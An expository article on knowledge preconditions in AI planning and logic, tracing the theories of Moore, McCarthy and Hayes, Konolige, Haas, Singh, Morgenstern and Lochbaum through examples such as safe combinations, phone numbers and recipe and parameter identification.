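# Knowledge preconditions for action: why an agent needs a recipe and must identify the parameters before it can act

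## What are knowledge preconditions?

A knowledge precondition is something an agent must know, or at least truly believe, before it can perform an action. Researchers in artificial intelligence, who use "agent" for any person or machine that acts, usually explain the idea with a combination safe. Almost anyone is physically able to turn the dial through the sequence that opens the safe, but only someone who knows the combination can open the safe by dialing it.

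Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, pointed out that incomplete knowledge puts two extra burdens on an agent. Before settling on a plan, the agent has to check whether it has the information the plan requires, as well as whether the plan is physically possible. It also has to work out how to get any missing information. For example, someone who does not know a safe's combination but has it on a piece of paper can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialing. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, makes the same point about a telephone. A caller may know that calling Smith requires dialing Smith's number, but not know whether that number is 221-1111, 221-1112 or 221-1113.

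### Physical and knowledge preconditions

Lochbaum's *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* (1995) distinguishes knowledge preconditions from physical ones with the example of picking up a tower of blocks. To pick up a particular tower, an agent must know how to pick up towers in general, be able to identify that tower, and have a free hand. The first two are knowledge preconditions, and the third is a physical precondition, meaning a condition in the world that must hold for the action to be possible.

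An agent can meet an action's physical preconditions but not its knowledge preconditions, or the reverse, and the two problems have different fixes. An agent whose hands are full can put something down, while one that has a free hand but can't tell which of four towers its partner meant has to look again or ask. Similarly, two equally dexterous people can stand in front of the same safe, and only one may be able to open it because only that person knows the combination.

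An action consists of an act-type and its parameters, the particular things to which the agent applies it. When an agent dials the combination of a safe, dialing is the act-type, and the combination and the safe are the parameters. A recipe for an act is a set of component acts and constraints on them. Performing the component acts under those constraints counts as performing the larger act. One recipe for telephoning a stranger has two component acts, looking up the number and dialing it, and a constraint that the looking up comes first. Component acts may need recipes of their own, down to basic-level actions, which the agent can do at will. For most people, pressing a telephone key is a basic-level action.

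Having a recipe is different from having a plan. Lochbaum observes in *A Collaborative Planning Model of Intentional Structure* (1998) that a person may know that one way to hijack a plane involves smuggling a gun aboard, yet not intend to hijack anything or have a particular plane or gun in mind. An agent can therefore have a recipe without having identified its parameters, so Lochbaum treats the recipe and the parameters as separate requirements.

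### Planners with complete knowledge

Early work in artificial intelligence paid little attention to any of this, and the design of its planning programs explains why. A classical planner starts from a description of the world and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. The best-known example is STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, designed for a robot that moved about and pushed objects. STRIPS represents the world as a set of logical statements, and each kind of action as an operator with three parts. The preconditions are statements that must hold before the robot can act. The deletions are statements that may no longer be true afterwards, and the additions are statements that become true. Moore gives the operator for pushing in this form, where At gives the place of an object and Atr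 the place of the robot:

```
Push(k, m, n): robot pushes object k from place m to place n
Preconditions: At(k, m), Atr(m)
Deletions:     Atr(m), At(k, m)
Additions:     Atr(n), At(k, n)
```

Anything not listed in the operator stays as it was. In Nilsson and Fikes's example, the robot is at place a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere but c. The program's plan is to go to c, push C to b, and then push B to k. The first push moves C away from c and also brings the robot to B.

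Every object in that example has a known, named location, and the planner needs only the name. The model describes objects and places but not what the robot knows. If B were in one of two rooms and the robot had to go and look, the model could not represent what the robot learned by looking. Moore found the same assumption of complete knowledge in almost every planning system of the 1970s, and many of them treated any statement they could not infer as false. These systems were built on the assumption that an agent can achieve a goal if it is physically able to perform an action that would bring the goal about. This assumption does no harm when the task is moving boxes around a mapped room, but it gives the wrong answer for the safe.

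Moore thought it too narrow to give each operator its own knowledge precondition. Dialing a combination would require knowing the combination, telephoning would require knowing the number, and pushing a block would require knowing where the destination is. Nothing in the system would connect these preconditions, although they are all instances of one requirement. This objection led to Moore's own theory, in which the requirement is that the agent know which action to perform.

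### The idea of the combination

By Moore's account, McCarthy and Hayes were the first in the field to notice the problem of knowledge preconditions, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They used what became known as the situation calculus, a logical notation in which result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that follows when person p does action a in situation s. They could easily express how to open a safe with a key in this notation. If p is at the safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open after p uses the key.

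With a combination the parallel breaks down. A person can have a key, but McCarthy and Hayes could not see what it would mean to have the number 34125. Nor does the rule need any such condition, because a safe opens for whoever manipulates it in accordance with its combination. They arrived at this:

at(p, sf, s) ∧ csafe(sf) → open(sf, result(p, opens2(sf, combination(sf)), s))

In words, if p is at sf and sf is a combination safe, then sf is open after p dials the combination of sf. The rule is true, but it leaves out the fact that p may have no idea what to dial. McCarthy and Hayes therefore introduced the notion of a feasible strategy. A strategy that would achieve a goal may be infeasible for a person who lacks some piece of knowledge or some ability. They treated dialing combination(sf) as infeasible for p, and added a new function, idea-of-combination(p, sf, s), which stands for whatever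 p takes the combination to be in situation s. Dialing *that* is feasible, since p presumably knows p's own idea. To say that p knows the combination is then to state an equation:

idea-of-combination(p, sf, s) = combination(sf)

Given the equation, one can prove that p is able to open the safe. McCarthy and Hayes treated telephone calls the same way. The caller looks the person up in the telephone book and then dials the caller's idea of the number, and a further premise guarantees that this idea matches the actual number after the lookup. So the first paper in artificial intelligence to discuss the problem already contained a plan with a step whose only purpose was to find something out.

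One of Moore's two objections is to the claim that an agent can achieve a goal whenever some action is both feasible for the agent and effective. Suppose a safe's combination is 11L-22R-33L, that is, eleven left, twenty-two right, thirty-three left. Dialing 11L-22R-33L is effective, because it will open the safe. It is also feasible for anyone who understands how to dial combinations, because the instruction contains nothing such a person might fail to know. The claim therefore implies that anyone who can work a dial can open the safe, even without knowing the combination.

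McCarthy and Hayes judge feasibility by how a strategy is described, and they allow that two descriptions of one act may differ in feasibility. This does not save the proposal, because the description that gives the numbers passes their test even if the person does not know that this sequence, out of all those they could dial, is the one that works.

Moore also objected that the function is ad hoc. Nothing in the logic ties idea-of-combination to combination, and every other term that someone might or might not know needs its own function, such as idea-of-phone-number for a telephone number. A single operator, idea-of, that applied to anything would be preferable. McCarthy and Hayes explained that they could not use one because they wanted to keep referential transparency, the property that one can replace any expression by an equal one without affecting the truth of a statement. Suppose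 that John's number is 3217580. Anyone who understands the numeral has the right idea of 3217580. Replace the numeral by "John's phone number", and it follows that everyone who understands the numeral knows John's number. In Moore's version, two safes happen to have the same combination, and with a general operator nobody could know one safe's combination without knowing the other's. McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged the drawback of separate functions and expected that they would eventually have to restrict the replacement of equals by equals.

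### Knowledge and possible worlds

Moore avoided this problem by using the possible-worlds account of knowledge, which he adapted from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. A possible world is a way things might be. An agent knows P when P is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows.

Take the simplest case, with only two worlds. Ann is standing in front of a locked safe whose combination is 11L-22R-33L. She remembers the first two numbers, and she remembers that the last is either 33 or 44. For all she knows, she might be in either of these worlds:

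| Statement | World 1 (last number 33) | World 2 (last number 44) | Does Ann know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safe is locked. | true | true | yes |
| Dialing the safe's combination opens the safe. | true | true | yes |
| Dialing 11L-22R-33L opens the safe. | true | false | no |

World 1 is the real one, so the last statement is true, but Ann does not know it. This answers Moore's first objection. Dialing 11L-22R-33L would work, and Ann is able to do it, but she cannot tell that this is the combination to dial. If she reads the combination on a piece of paper, world 2 is no longer compatible with what she knows, and the last "no" becomes "yes".

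The second objection no longer applies either, because an expression can now name different things in different worlds. "The combination of the safe" names 11L-22R-33L in world 1 and 11L-22R-44L in world 2, so we don't need a separate function for Ann's idea of it. The numerals name the same sequence in both worlds. Philosophers call an expression that names the same thing in every possible world a rigid designator. Two expressions are interchangeable in a statement about Ann's knowledge only if they name the same thing in every world compatible with what she knows, so naming the same thing in the real world is not enough.

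The account also separates knowing *that* something has a combination from knowing *what* the combination is:

Know(Ann, ∃x (combination(sf) = x))

∃x Know(Ann, combination(sf) = x)

The upper formula is true if the safe has a combination in each of Ann's worlds, even if the combination differs between them. The lower one is true only if a single x is the combination in all of them. For Ann, the upper formula is true and the lower one is false. On this view, an agent knows what something is when only one possibility for it remains.

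Moore built other properties of knowledge into the relation between worlds. The real world is always among those compatible with what an agent knows, so nobody knows anything false. An agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. This matters for a plan of several steps, because the agent has to foresee what it will still know later. But agents are not always aware of what they do not know. Someone with a false belief, for example, does not know the thing believed and is unlikely to realize that.

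This account also has the less plausible consequence that agents know everything that follows logically from what they know, because it is true in all the same worlds. If Ann, who is still unsure between 33 and 44, reads a note stating that the product of the three numbers is 7,986, the account implies that she immediately knows the combination, even if she hasn't done the arithmetic. Moore knew that people do not draw every conclusion open to them, and in the later version compared the assumption to the frictionless case in physics. The assumption is harmless for simple dialing and reading, but it overstates what agents can do when working out what to do is the hard part.

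### Two conditions and three disputes

Knowledge preconditions are, informally, what an agent must know before it can act. It must have a recipe for the act, unless the act is basic-level (the has-recipe condition), and a description of each parameter that is good enough for that act (the identify-parameters condition). Both conditions come from observations in Morgenstern's *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans* (1987), and Lochbaum later defined them explicitly. A locksmith who has never seen a particular safe may have a recipe for opening it but not know the combination, and so fail the identify-parameters condition. An heir who finds the combination in a will but has never used a combination dial can identify the parameters but has no recipe.

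There is no agreement on how much "know" requires. Moore held that knowledge is more than true belief, since a compulsive gambler who is sure a number will win does not know that it will, even if it does. Lochbaum states the conditions in terms of belief to allow for mistaken agents, but grants that an agent with wrong beliefs about recipes and parameters will not succeed. It is also unclear how good a description of a parameter must be. A postal address identifies John's house well enough for sending a letter, but a visitor may do better with "the only yellow house on Cherry Street".

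Skills such as swimming are another difficulty. Knowing a combination is knowing a fact, and a recipe can be written down, but swimming seems unlike either. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is in general not a matter of knowing facts.

Philosophers also disagree about whether acting intentionally requires such knowledge. For example, a thief who doesn't know a safe's combination and has time for only one attempt might dial a guess, hoping to open the safe, and succeed. People's judgments differ on whether the thief opened it intentionally.

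## When does an agent know which action a description names?

Moore's answer to the problem of the safe is that almost all knowledge preconditions reduce to the requirement that an agent know what action to take to reach its goal. Moore developed this answer in a 1979 dissertation, published as a report in 1980. *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* (Moore 1985) refined it, mainly in its treatment of plans with several steps.

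On this view, an agent needs the combination of a safe to know what action "dialing the combination of the safe" is, so knowing the combination is not really a precondition for dialing it. In the same way, someone logging in to a computer needs the password to know what action "typing the password" is. A designer who describes an action to a planning program can therefore give its physical preconditions and effects, and leave out what the agent must know.

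The requirement also covers actions that seem to need no knowledge, such as moving a block. A robot told to move "my favorite block back to its original position" could be as unsure what to do as one told to dial a safe's combination. Moore explains that people presume a robot knows which block to move and where to put it, but don't presume that someone who wants to open a safe or call someone knows the number.

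### Descriptions that work like programs

On Moore's account, an agent knows what something is when its knowledge leaves only one possibility for it. The agent usually does this with a standard name, a name that people understand just by knowing the language, such as "ten" or "321-1234". Anyone who knows English knows which number is ten, but they need to know a fact about a pile of cubes to know which number is the number of cubes in it. Standard names are rigid designators, so a person who knows that Bill's telephone number is 321-1234 knows what Bill's number is. Knowing only that Bill and Mary have the same number is not enough.

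According to Moore, to know what action a description names, an agent normally needs a rigid designator for the action and must know that the designator and the description name the same action. If acting requires no other knowledge, the rigid designator must contain everything the agent has to know to act. Moore concludes that a rigid designator of an action is an executable description of it, as a computer program is of a computation. An agent with an executable description may still be unable to act because it lacks a physical precondition, such as a free hand, just as a correct program can crash when it runs.

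Most actions have no name of their own, so Moore builds their designators from parts. A rigid function is one that yields a rigid designator whenever its arguments are rigid designators. Moore assumes that everyone knows how to dial combinations in general, so he treats Dial as a rigid function. Dial(11L-22R-33L, sf) is then rigid, because both the sequence and the name of the safe are. Dial(combination(sf), sf) is not rigid, because it names different acts in the two worlds of Ann, who can't remember whether the last number is 33 or 44. She knows how to dial and which safe to dial on, but she does not know which act this description names.

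Stacking blocks needs a further step. Someone can know exactly which blocks B and C are and still be unable to put B on C, because they don't know where the blocks are. Puton is therefore not a rigid function. Moore could have added a special rule that Puton requires knowing the locations of the blocks, but this would have brought back the separate preconditions that the theory was meant to remove. Instead, Moore assumes that everyone knows a definition of Puton in terms of simpler actions:

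```
Puton(x1, x2) =
    Movehand(Location(x1))
    Grasp
    Movehand(Location(Top(x2)))
    Ungrasp
```

Movehand, Grasp and Ungrasp are rigid, but if the agent doesn't know where B is, Location(B) names different places in different worlds, so the agent doesn't know which movement Movehand(Location(B)) is. The need to know the locations follows from the definition, because they appear in it. Moore adds that a practical system would store this result rather than work it out again for every block.

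### Being able to reach a goal

Knowing what an action is does not make it useful. Ann knows exactly what it would be to dial 11L-22R-33L. Moore therefore defines an operator, Can, that connects an agent, an action description and a goal. For a simple action, one that does not break down into further actions, Can(A, Act, P) means that A knows what action Act describes and knows that doing it will bring about P. In symbols:

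Can(A, Act, P) ↔ ∃x Know(A, x = Act ∧ Res(Do(A, Act), P))

Do(A, Act) is the event of A performing the action, and Res(E, P) means that event E is possible and that P would be true after it. The agent must therefore know that the physical preconditions hold, because otherwise it would not know that the action is possible.

Moore could combine knowledge with the results of actions in this formula because the theory treats the situations before and after an action as possible worlds. According to *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), he proposed this approach to formalize incomplete knowledge, and the later epistemic situation calculus still uses it, defining a robot's knowledge by the situations the robot considers possible alternatives to its own.

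For Ann, Can fails under either description of what she would have to do, but for opposite reasons:

| Description of the act | Does Ann know which act it names? | Does Ann know that the act opens the safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Dial(combination(sf), sf) | no | yes |
| Dial(11L-22R-33L, sf) | yes | no |

McCarthy and Hayes's feasibility test missed the "no" in the lower row because it did not check whether the agent knows that the act will work.

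Moore also shows that someone who knows the combination can open the safe. Suppose that John is at a safe and knows its combination. Then a single sequence, C, is the combination in every world compatible with what John knows. Since Dial is rigid, "dialing the combination of the safe" names the same act in all these worlds as in the real world, namely dialing C on that safe. John is at the safe in each of these worlds, so the act is possible, and it opens the safe because C is the combination. John therefore knows which act the description names and knows that it will open the safe.

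Moore's formal proof takes 28 lines, and none of its premises is that opening a safe requires knowing the combination. One premise is that when an agent and an object are in the same place, the agent knows that they are. Moore admits that this is not strictly true, because the safe might be hidden behind something.

### One act under several descriptions

Whether Can holds depends on how one describes the act. Suppose that two safes happen to have the same combination, and that Ben knows the combination of the first safe but not that of the second. These descriptions then name the same act:

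- dialing the first safe's combination on the first safe
- dialing the second safe's combination on the first safe

Ben can open the first safe by following the upper description. He cannot open it by following the lower one, because in some worlds compatible with what he knows the second safe has a different combination. If he were given an instruction in those words, he would not know what to do, even though he is able to perform the action and knows another description of it.

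In Moore's theory, one description can replace another if the agent knows that they name the same act. Once Ben learns that the combinations are the same, either description can replace the other. Lochbaum's rule is stricter and allows the replacement only if the descriptions themselves are the same. Neither rule assumes that an agent who knows an act under one description knows it under every description. In Lochbaum's account, the substitution rule doesn't cover the agent's knowledge that two descriptions match, which is handled separately.

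So a single failure of Can shows little about what an agent is able to do. Ann's inability to open the safe means that no description of the right act is one she both understands well enough to execute and knows will work.

### Konolige's alternative to possible worlds

An agent in Moore's theory knows everything that follows from what it knows, so possible worlds are a poor way to describe agents that reason slowly or badly. Konolige (1980) objected to this in *A First-Order Formalization of Knowledge and Action for a Multiagent Planning System*, and also found possible worlds complicated and sometimes unintuitive to reason with. Konolige instead proposed a syntactic theory, in which an agent's beliefs are sentences.

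The theory represents an agent's beliefs as sentences in an object language and uses a metalanguage to talk about those sentences. An agent starts with some basic facts and rules, and believes whatever it can prove from them. It knows a sentence if it believes it and the sentence is true. For example, suppose an agent's basic beliefs are that block B is on block C, and that a block is not clear if another block is on it. The agent can prove that C is not clear, so it believes this too.

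The advantage is that the rules of proof can be imperfect, so one can describe an agent that misses certain conclusions by giving it weaker rules. Konolige did not work out such rules, however, and for simplicity let agents deduce every logical consequence of their beliefs. The agents in the worked examples are therefore as idealized as Moore's.

Konolige also needed to define what it means to know which thing something is, such as who murdered John. Konolige requires the agent to believe "N murdered John" for some standard name N, which is a name that denotes the same individual in every model of the language, that is, under every interpretation the theory allows. Without this requirement, N could be "John's murderer", and the belief would be trivial.

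Konolige treats actions the same way. He assumes that all agents know the general procedures, and he forms an action's standard name from the procedure's name and the standard names of its parameters. An agent that doesn't know which oven is John's can't execute light(oven(John)), because oven(John) is not a standard name. This is Moore's account of executable actions, with sentences in place of possible worlds. The two theories of knowledge give almost the same answer about when an agent knows enough to act, so any problem with standard names affects both.

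### Which names let an agent act?

In *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, Haas (1983) argued that knowing a rigid designator for a parameter is not always enough to act. Suppose you know that Mary's telephone number is six times thirty-one squared. This expression is a rigid designator because it names 5766 in every possible world, so the theories of both Moore and Konolige imply that you know how to call Mary. But you have to do the arithmetic first, which may be hard without pencil and paper.

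One can partly blame the assumption that agents know all the consequences of their knowledge, since such an agent would already have the answer. But the example also shows that rigidity does not make a name useful. Haas points out that people need the arabic numeral for Mary's number because telephones have arabic numerals. If telephones had roman numerals, callers would need those instead, even though both kinds of numeral are equally rigid.

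An agent can also act without a standard name. John may tell you that his house is the grey one opposite the Star Market. You can find his house if you can find the market, even though the description does not pick out the same house in every possible world. Konolige conceded in a footnote that a caller doesn't need a standard name for a telephone operator to ask for information, and after two calls may not know whether the same person answered both times. Moore, too, allowed that someone who picks up an unusual rock and pockets it knows what is in the pocket, although the language has no name for that rock. But he left the other ways of knowing what something is to epistemology.

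Moore's treatment of Puton suggests a reply to some of these cases. If visiting John is defined as going to a certain place, the visitor has to know the place but doesn't have to identify the house in any other way. If calling the operator is defined as dialing a certain number, the caller has to know only the number. The reply works by shifting the requirement from the things people ordinarily mention to the parameters of simpler actions. It doesn't settle what counts as identifying those parameters, which may vary with the purpose. Haas observes that someone lost in a strange city can tell a companion that they don't know where the two of them are, and then truthfully tell a caller that they know where the companion is ("right here").

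Haas himself proposed that a robot knows how to perform an action if it knows which program to run. A robot acts by running programs that send commands to its effectors, the devices that turn commands into movement. An effector accepts only commands in a certain form. To turn a joint of its arm by some number of degrees, for instance, a robot may have to put a binary numeral in a particular register, and no other name for the number will work.

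For the call to Mary, Haas gives a program for a push-button telephone. The robot looks at the telephone until its sensors detect the numeral 5 at some position in its field of view, such as coordinates (128, 100). It then sends its hand the command to push at (128, 100), and does the same for 7, 6 and 6. The robot needs the digits so that it can match them with the marks on the buttons, which it can't do in a pitch-dark room. Moore and Konolige treated dialing as a single basic action, so they would have to add light as a separate precondition. Haas derives this precondition from the general rule that one can't see in the dark.

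Moore could have broken dialing down as Puton was broken down, with a movement to the location of each button, and the robot in the dark would then fail because it doesn't know the locations. Haas adds that the breakdown should stop at commands the body can carry out, and that an executable description should use the names those commands accept. This rule is quite definite for a particular robot but harder to apply to people, since nobody knows, in anything like this form, what commands the brain sends to the hand, and most people could not state them.

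A robot's commands don't determine exactly what it does. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* considers actions such as advance(x, y), where x is the distance a robot intends to move and y is the distance it actually moves. The robot chooses x, but it does not find out y even after it has moved. If it had to know exactly which action it was performing, it could never advance. The paper therefore specifies, for each action, the other actions that the agent can't tell apart from it.

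Moore had noticed a milder version of this problem. Many different hand movements count as dialing a given combination, so Dial(11L-22R-33L, sf) should name a class of actions. Moore thought the theory would be easy to adjust and did not pursue the matter. With that adjustment, the agent must know which class of actions to choose from and that any action in the class will achieve the goal. A robot that has to stop within a centimeter of a wall, and whose wheels may slip by five centimeters, does not meet the second condition.

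### Skills and reacting

The word "almost" in Moore's thesis allows for skills. His account of knowing what action to take suits actions that one person can tell another how to perform, unlike riding a bicycle, playing the piano or speaking a language. Someone might know all about musical notation and the best fingering for each chord but be unable to play for lack of practice. Moore held that the difference between this person and a concert pianist is not one of knowledge, in the relevant sense, and is probably physiological. The theory therefore treats skills as physical preconditions, like being at the safe. For example, being able to read is a precondition for reading.

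This keeps the reduction intact, but only by deciding that skills are not knowledge. It also creates a problem, because Can requires an agent to know that its action will succeed, and therefore that it has the necessary skill. For reading, Moore adds the rule that everyone who can read knows that they can. A similar rule for cycling would be less plausible, because someone who has not ridden for forty years may doubt whether they still can, yet ride home without trouble. By Moore's definition, this person could not get home by cycling, since they did not know that it would work.

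Singh, in *Know-How*, counts such abilities as know-how. For example, a robot that helps a disabled person has to know how to climb stairs, and for a particular design this may consist of having charged batteries, a light load and legs that extend far enough. Moore would call these conditions physical. Singh objects that Moore and Morgenstern describe the facts an agent must know to execute a plan, but not know-how itself. An agent may leave its umbrella closed in the rain because it does not believe that it is raining, because it wants to get wet, or because it does not know how to open an umbrella.

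Singh also objects that Moore's approach was designed for agents that work from plans and does not suit agents that act largely by reacting to events. Other events can happen while an agent is acting, unlike in a board game, where the opponent waits for a turn. Sliding a mug across a table normally just moves it, but its contents may spill if someone puts a hand in the way. Moore's theory, however, assumes that an action in a given situation has only one outcome.

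Under Singh's definition, an agent is able to achieve something if it can force the result through its choice of actions, whatever else happens. For example, a sailor may head for the equator and set the sails there to suit the wind. The sailor is able to reach the destination if, for each wind that may be blowing, some setting will work. The sailor doesn't need a plan that specifies these choices in advance.

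This definition leaves out knowledge, so under it Ann is able to open her safe, because one of the sequences she could dial would open it. Singh recognizes that even agents that can't make the right choices have ability in this sense, and so adds the agent's beliefs to get from ability to know-how. Reacting to events does not remove Moore's problem, because the agent still has to pick out the action that will work, which Ann cannot do.

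## What do the has-recipe and identify-parameters conditions require?

Moore and Konolige assumed that every agent knows the general procedures, so their theories don't cover someone who has a safe's combination but has never used a combination dial. Morgenstern held that agents need recipes as well as parameters, and Lochbaum later formally defined both requirements.

### Morgenstern's aims and logic

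In Moore's examples, an agent that lacks information gets it on its own, for instance by reading the combination off a piece of paper. Morgenstern wanted a theory that also covers plans in which an agent asks someone else. According to *Know-How*, this theory keeps a requirement close to Moore's, under which an agent knows how to perform a plan if, roughly, it knows all the rigid designators the plan calls for.

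An agent that plans to ask for information must be able to reason about knowledge it does not have. Suppose a nurse wants to find out whether a patient has appendicitis and believes that Kathy knows a rule for diagnosing it from the symptoms. To plan to ask Kathy, the nurse has to reason about the rule without knowing what it is. Davis and Morgenstern's tutorial notes, *Epistemic Logic and its Applications* (dated 1983, though they cite work from 1993), give Kathy's knowledge of such a rule as an example of something that possible-worlds theories can express only clumsily, if at all.

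Morgenstern's 1988 thesis and Konolige's theory of beliefs as sentences both take the syntactic approach, which treats knowledge as a relation between an agent and a string of characters. Davis and Morgenstern compare the difference between the two approaches to that between indirect and direct quotation. "John said that he was hungry" gives the content of the remark, while "John said 'I am hungry'" also gives the words, so one can also discuss how the remark began or ended. Similarly, a syntactic theory can state directly that Vladimir knows the first 26 digits of pi, or that John knows something that Bill does not.

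This expressive power allows a contradiction called the Knower's Paradox. Suppose a sentence S is equivalent to "Ann does not know S". If S were false, Ann would know S, and since nobody can know something false, S would be true. So S must be true. This argument uses only logic and the principle that whatever is known is true, and the theory assumes that agents know everything that follows from these. Ann therefore knows S, which contradicts S. A theory can avoid the paradox by restricting the language so that nobody can write such a sentence, or by using a logic in which some sentences are neither true nor false. Syntactic theories are also awkward to write down, and Davis and Morgenstern knew of no effective way to automate reasoning in them.

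### Five observations

Lochbaum took five observations from Morgenstern's 1987 paper and restated them in terms of recipes:

1. Agents need to know recipes for the acts they perform. Lochbaum's relation has.recipe expresses this directly.
2. Every agent can do some acts without a recipe. Otherwise each step of a recipe would need a recipe of its own, and no agent could ever begin. The definition of has.recipe therefore makes an exception for basic-level actions.
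3. Agents must be able to identify the parameters of their acts. The relation id.params expresses this.
4. Agents may know an act under some descriptions but not others, as Ben did with the two safes. Both relations therefore apply to descriptions of acts.
5. Agents know that what they need to know for a complex act comes from what they need to know for its component acts. Lochbaum accounts for this by applying has.recipe again to each component act in a plan.

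### Having a recipe

The relation has.recipe(G, act, R, T) means that G, who may be one agent or a group, has the recipe R for an act at time T. With some of the symbols spelled out, Lochbaum's definition is:

```
has.recipe(G, act, R, T) ⇔
   [ basic.level(act) ∧ BEL(G, basic.level(act), T) ∧ R = R_Empty ]
 ∨ [ ¬basic.level(act) ∧ R = {component acts, constraints} ∧
       ( (G is one agent ∧ BEL(G, R ∈ Recipes(act), T))
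       ∨ (G is a group   ∧ MB(G, R ∈ Recipes(act), T)) ) ]
```

BEL stands for belief. MB stands for mutual belief, which means that each group member believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. Recipes(act) is the set of all recipes for the act.

The first bracket covers basic-level actions, such as pressing a telephone key. Their recipe is the empty one, which has no component acts. The agent must be able to do the act at will and must believe that they can. The hesitant cyclist who is a problem for Moore's definition of ability is therefore a problem here too. If cycling is basic-level for someone who doubts that they can still ride, they fail the first bracket because of the doubt and the second because it covers only acts that are not basic-level. Such a person lacks even an empty recipe.

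The second bracket covers all other cases. The agent must believe that a particular set of acts and constraints is a recipe for the act.

The has.recipe condition requires an agent to know an act's component acts, but not how to perform each one. A caller who has never used a telephone directory can satisfy it for telephoning a stranger, because the caller knows that one looks up the number and dials it. In the framework that Lochbaum uses, however, an agent with a full plan for an act intends to perform each component act, believes that it can, and has a full plan for that act too. The caller has no recipe for looking up a number, so the caller's plan is incomplete. Basic-level actions need no further recipe.

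Lochbaum does not analyze the set Recipes(act) any further. Horton and Hirst (1993) raised a related problem about planning programs, which often store a plan with a list of its steps. Many of these programs assume that performing the steps is enough to carry out the plan, but this assumption is part of the search procedure and is not stated in the stored plan. The definition of has.recipe has a similar gap. If a cook's instructions for hollandaise leave out that the heat must be low, the definition gives no way to decide whether they are a recipe with a missing constraint or no recipe at all.

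### Identifying the parameters

An agent satisfies id.params if it can identify every parameter of the act, and it can identify a parameter if it has a description of it that is suitable for that act. Lochbaum expresses this in two steps, the second of which defines what it is to have a suitable description (has.sat.descr):

```
id.params(G, act-type(p1, ..., pn), T) ⇔
   for every i from 1 to n:  has.sat.descr(G, pi, F(act-type, pi), T)

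has.sat.descr(G, P, C, T) ⇔
   [ G is one agent ∧
     ∃P′ BEL(G, [P′ ∈ IS(G, P, T) ∧ suff.for.id(C, P′)], T) ]
 ∨ [ G is a group ∧
     ∃P′ MB(G, for every member Gj of G:
               [P′ ∈ IS(Gj, P, T) ∧ suff.for.id(C, P′)], T) ]
```

The function F takes an act-type and a parameter and returns an identification constraint C, a condition that a description must meet to be useful for that act. IS(G, P, T) is G's individuating set, a notion Lochbaum adopted from Kronfeld's *Donnellan's Distinction and a Computational Model of Reference*. The set contains every expression that G believes denotes the thing described as P, including P itself. The predicate suff.for.id(C, P′) is true if the description P′ meets the constraint C. The agent needs at least one description of the thing that meets the constraint.

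Lochbaum's main example comes from Appelt's *Some Pragmatic Issues in the Planning of Definite and Indefinite Noun Phrases*. Appelt observed that what one has to know about "John's residence" may be quite different depending on whether one wants to visit John or mail him a letter. Suppose Carol wants to mail him a letter. Her individuating set for his house includes "John's residence", "14 Cherry Street" and "the only yellow house on Cherry Street".

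For the act-type of mailing and the parameter "John's residence", F returns the constraint that the description be a postal address. "14 Cherry Street" meets it, so Carol has a suitable description of the house. She must also be able to identify the letter, which is the other parameter, and for this "the envelope on my desk" may be enough. If she wants to visit John instead, F returns a different constraint, and the descriptions fare differently:

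| Carol's description of the house | Suitable for mailing a letter? | Suitable for a visit? |
|---|---|---|
| "John's residence" | no | no |
| "14 Cherry Street" | yes | only if she can find the house from its number |
| "the only yellow house on Cherry Street" | no | yes |

The upper row shows why an accurate description is not always enough. "John's residence" picks out exactly one house, and Carol may be certain of that, but she can't use the description to address an envelope or recognize the house. Lochbaum gives a similar example about two people who need to move traffic off one computer in a network. If one asks which computer should take the traffic, "the node with the lightest traffic" is not a useful answer, but a name such as "node41" is.

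The definition is stricter for groups, because the members must mutually believe that a single description is in all their sets and is suitable. Suppose Carol and Dan are to carry a piano to John's house. Carol knows it as the yellow one, and Dan as the one where his aunt used to live. Each of them could find the house, but the only description they share is "John's residence", so the pair fails the condition until one of them tells the other more. A shared description lets them check beforehand that they mean the same house, which matters if either may be mistaken. The condition seems too demanding, though, if all that matters is that they arrive at the same house.

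### Why the conditions apply to descriptions

Lochbaum uses a telephone number to show why the conditions apply to descriptions rather than to the objects described. If the speech lab's number is 555-1234, then dialing 555-1234 and dialing the speech lab's number are the same act. If the conditions applied to the act itself, anyone who can read digits would know enough to call the speech lab, which is the problem McCarthy and Hayes had with John's number. Lochbaum prevents this with a rule that only identical descriptions can replace each other.

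On its own, this rule would be too strict. Someone who has just learned that the speech lab's number is 555-1234 should be able to follow the instruction "dial the speech lab's number", although the instruction does not contain the digits. The individuating set allows this because, once the caller believes that both expressions denote the same number, "555-1234" belongs to the caller's set for "the speech lab's number" and is a suitable description for dialing.

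The has.recipe relation has no counterpart to the individuating set. Suppose a cook knows a recipe for hollandaise, and a customer asks for "the sauce that goes on eggs Benedict". If the cook knows that this sauce is hollandaise, the cook should count as having a recipe for it. Under the definition, however, the cook has one only if they also infer that the recipe is for the sauce that goes on eggs Benedict. The inference is trivial here, but Lochbaum's definitions do not provide it, so it has to come from the theory of belief they are combined with.

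### Belief instead of knowledge

Morgenstern's observations are about knowledge, but Lochbaum's definitions use belief, so they also cover agents who are mistaken. Suppose John has moved away from Cherry Street and Carol has not heard. She still believes that "14 Cherry Street" denotes his residence, so the address is still in her individuating set. She therefore satisfies id.params for mailing him a letter, even though the letter will go to the wrong house.

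The condition is therefore too weak to guarantee success, but it correctly predicts what Carol will do. She won't ask anyone for John's address, because she thinks she has it. If the condition required knowledge, she would fail to meet it without being able to notice.

Lochbaum used the conditions to explain why people who are working together ask each other questions, and argued that requiring them to *know* the recipes and parameters would be too strong. Belief suits that purpose better, since people ask about what they think they lack. It works less well as an account of what an agent can actually do. The theory has one operator for "can bring about" and another for "believes it can bring about", and in the 1998 version both require the agent to have a recipe, identify the parameters, and be able to satisfy the recipe's constraints. In both operators, has.recipe and id.params are defined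 in terms of belief. So, as far as these two conditions go, Carol *can* mail a letter to John's residence, not just believe that she can.

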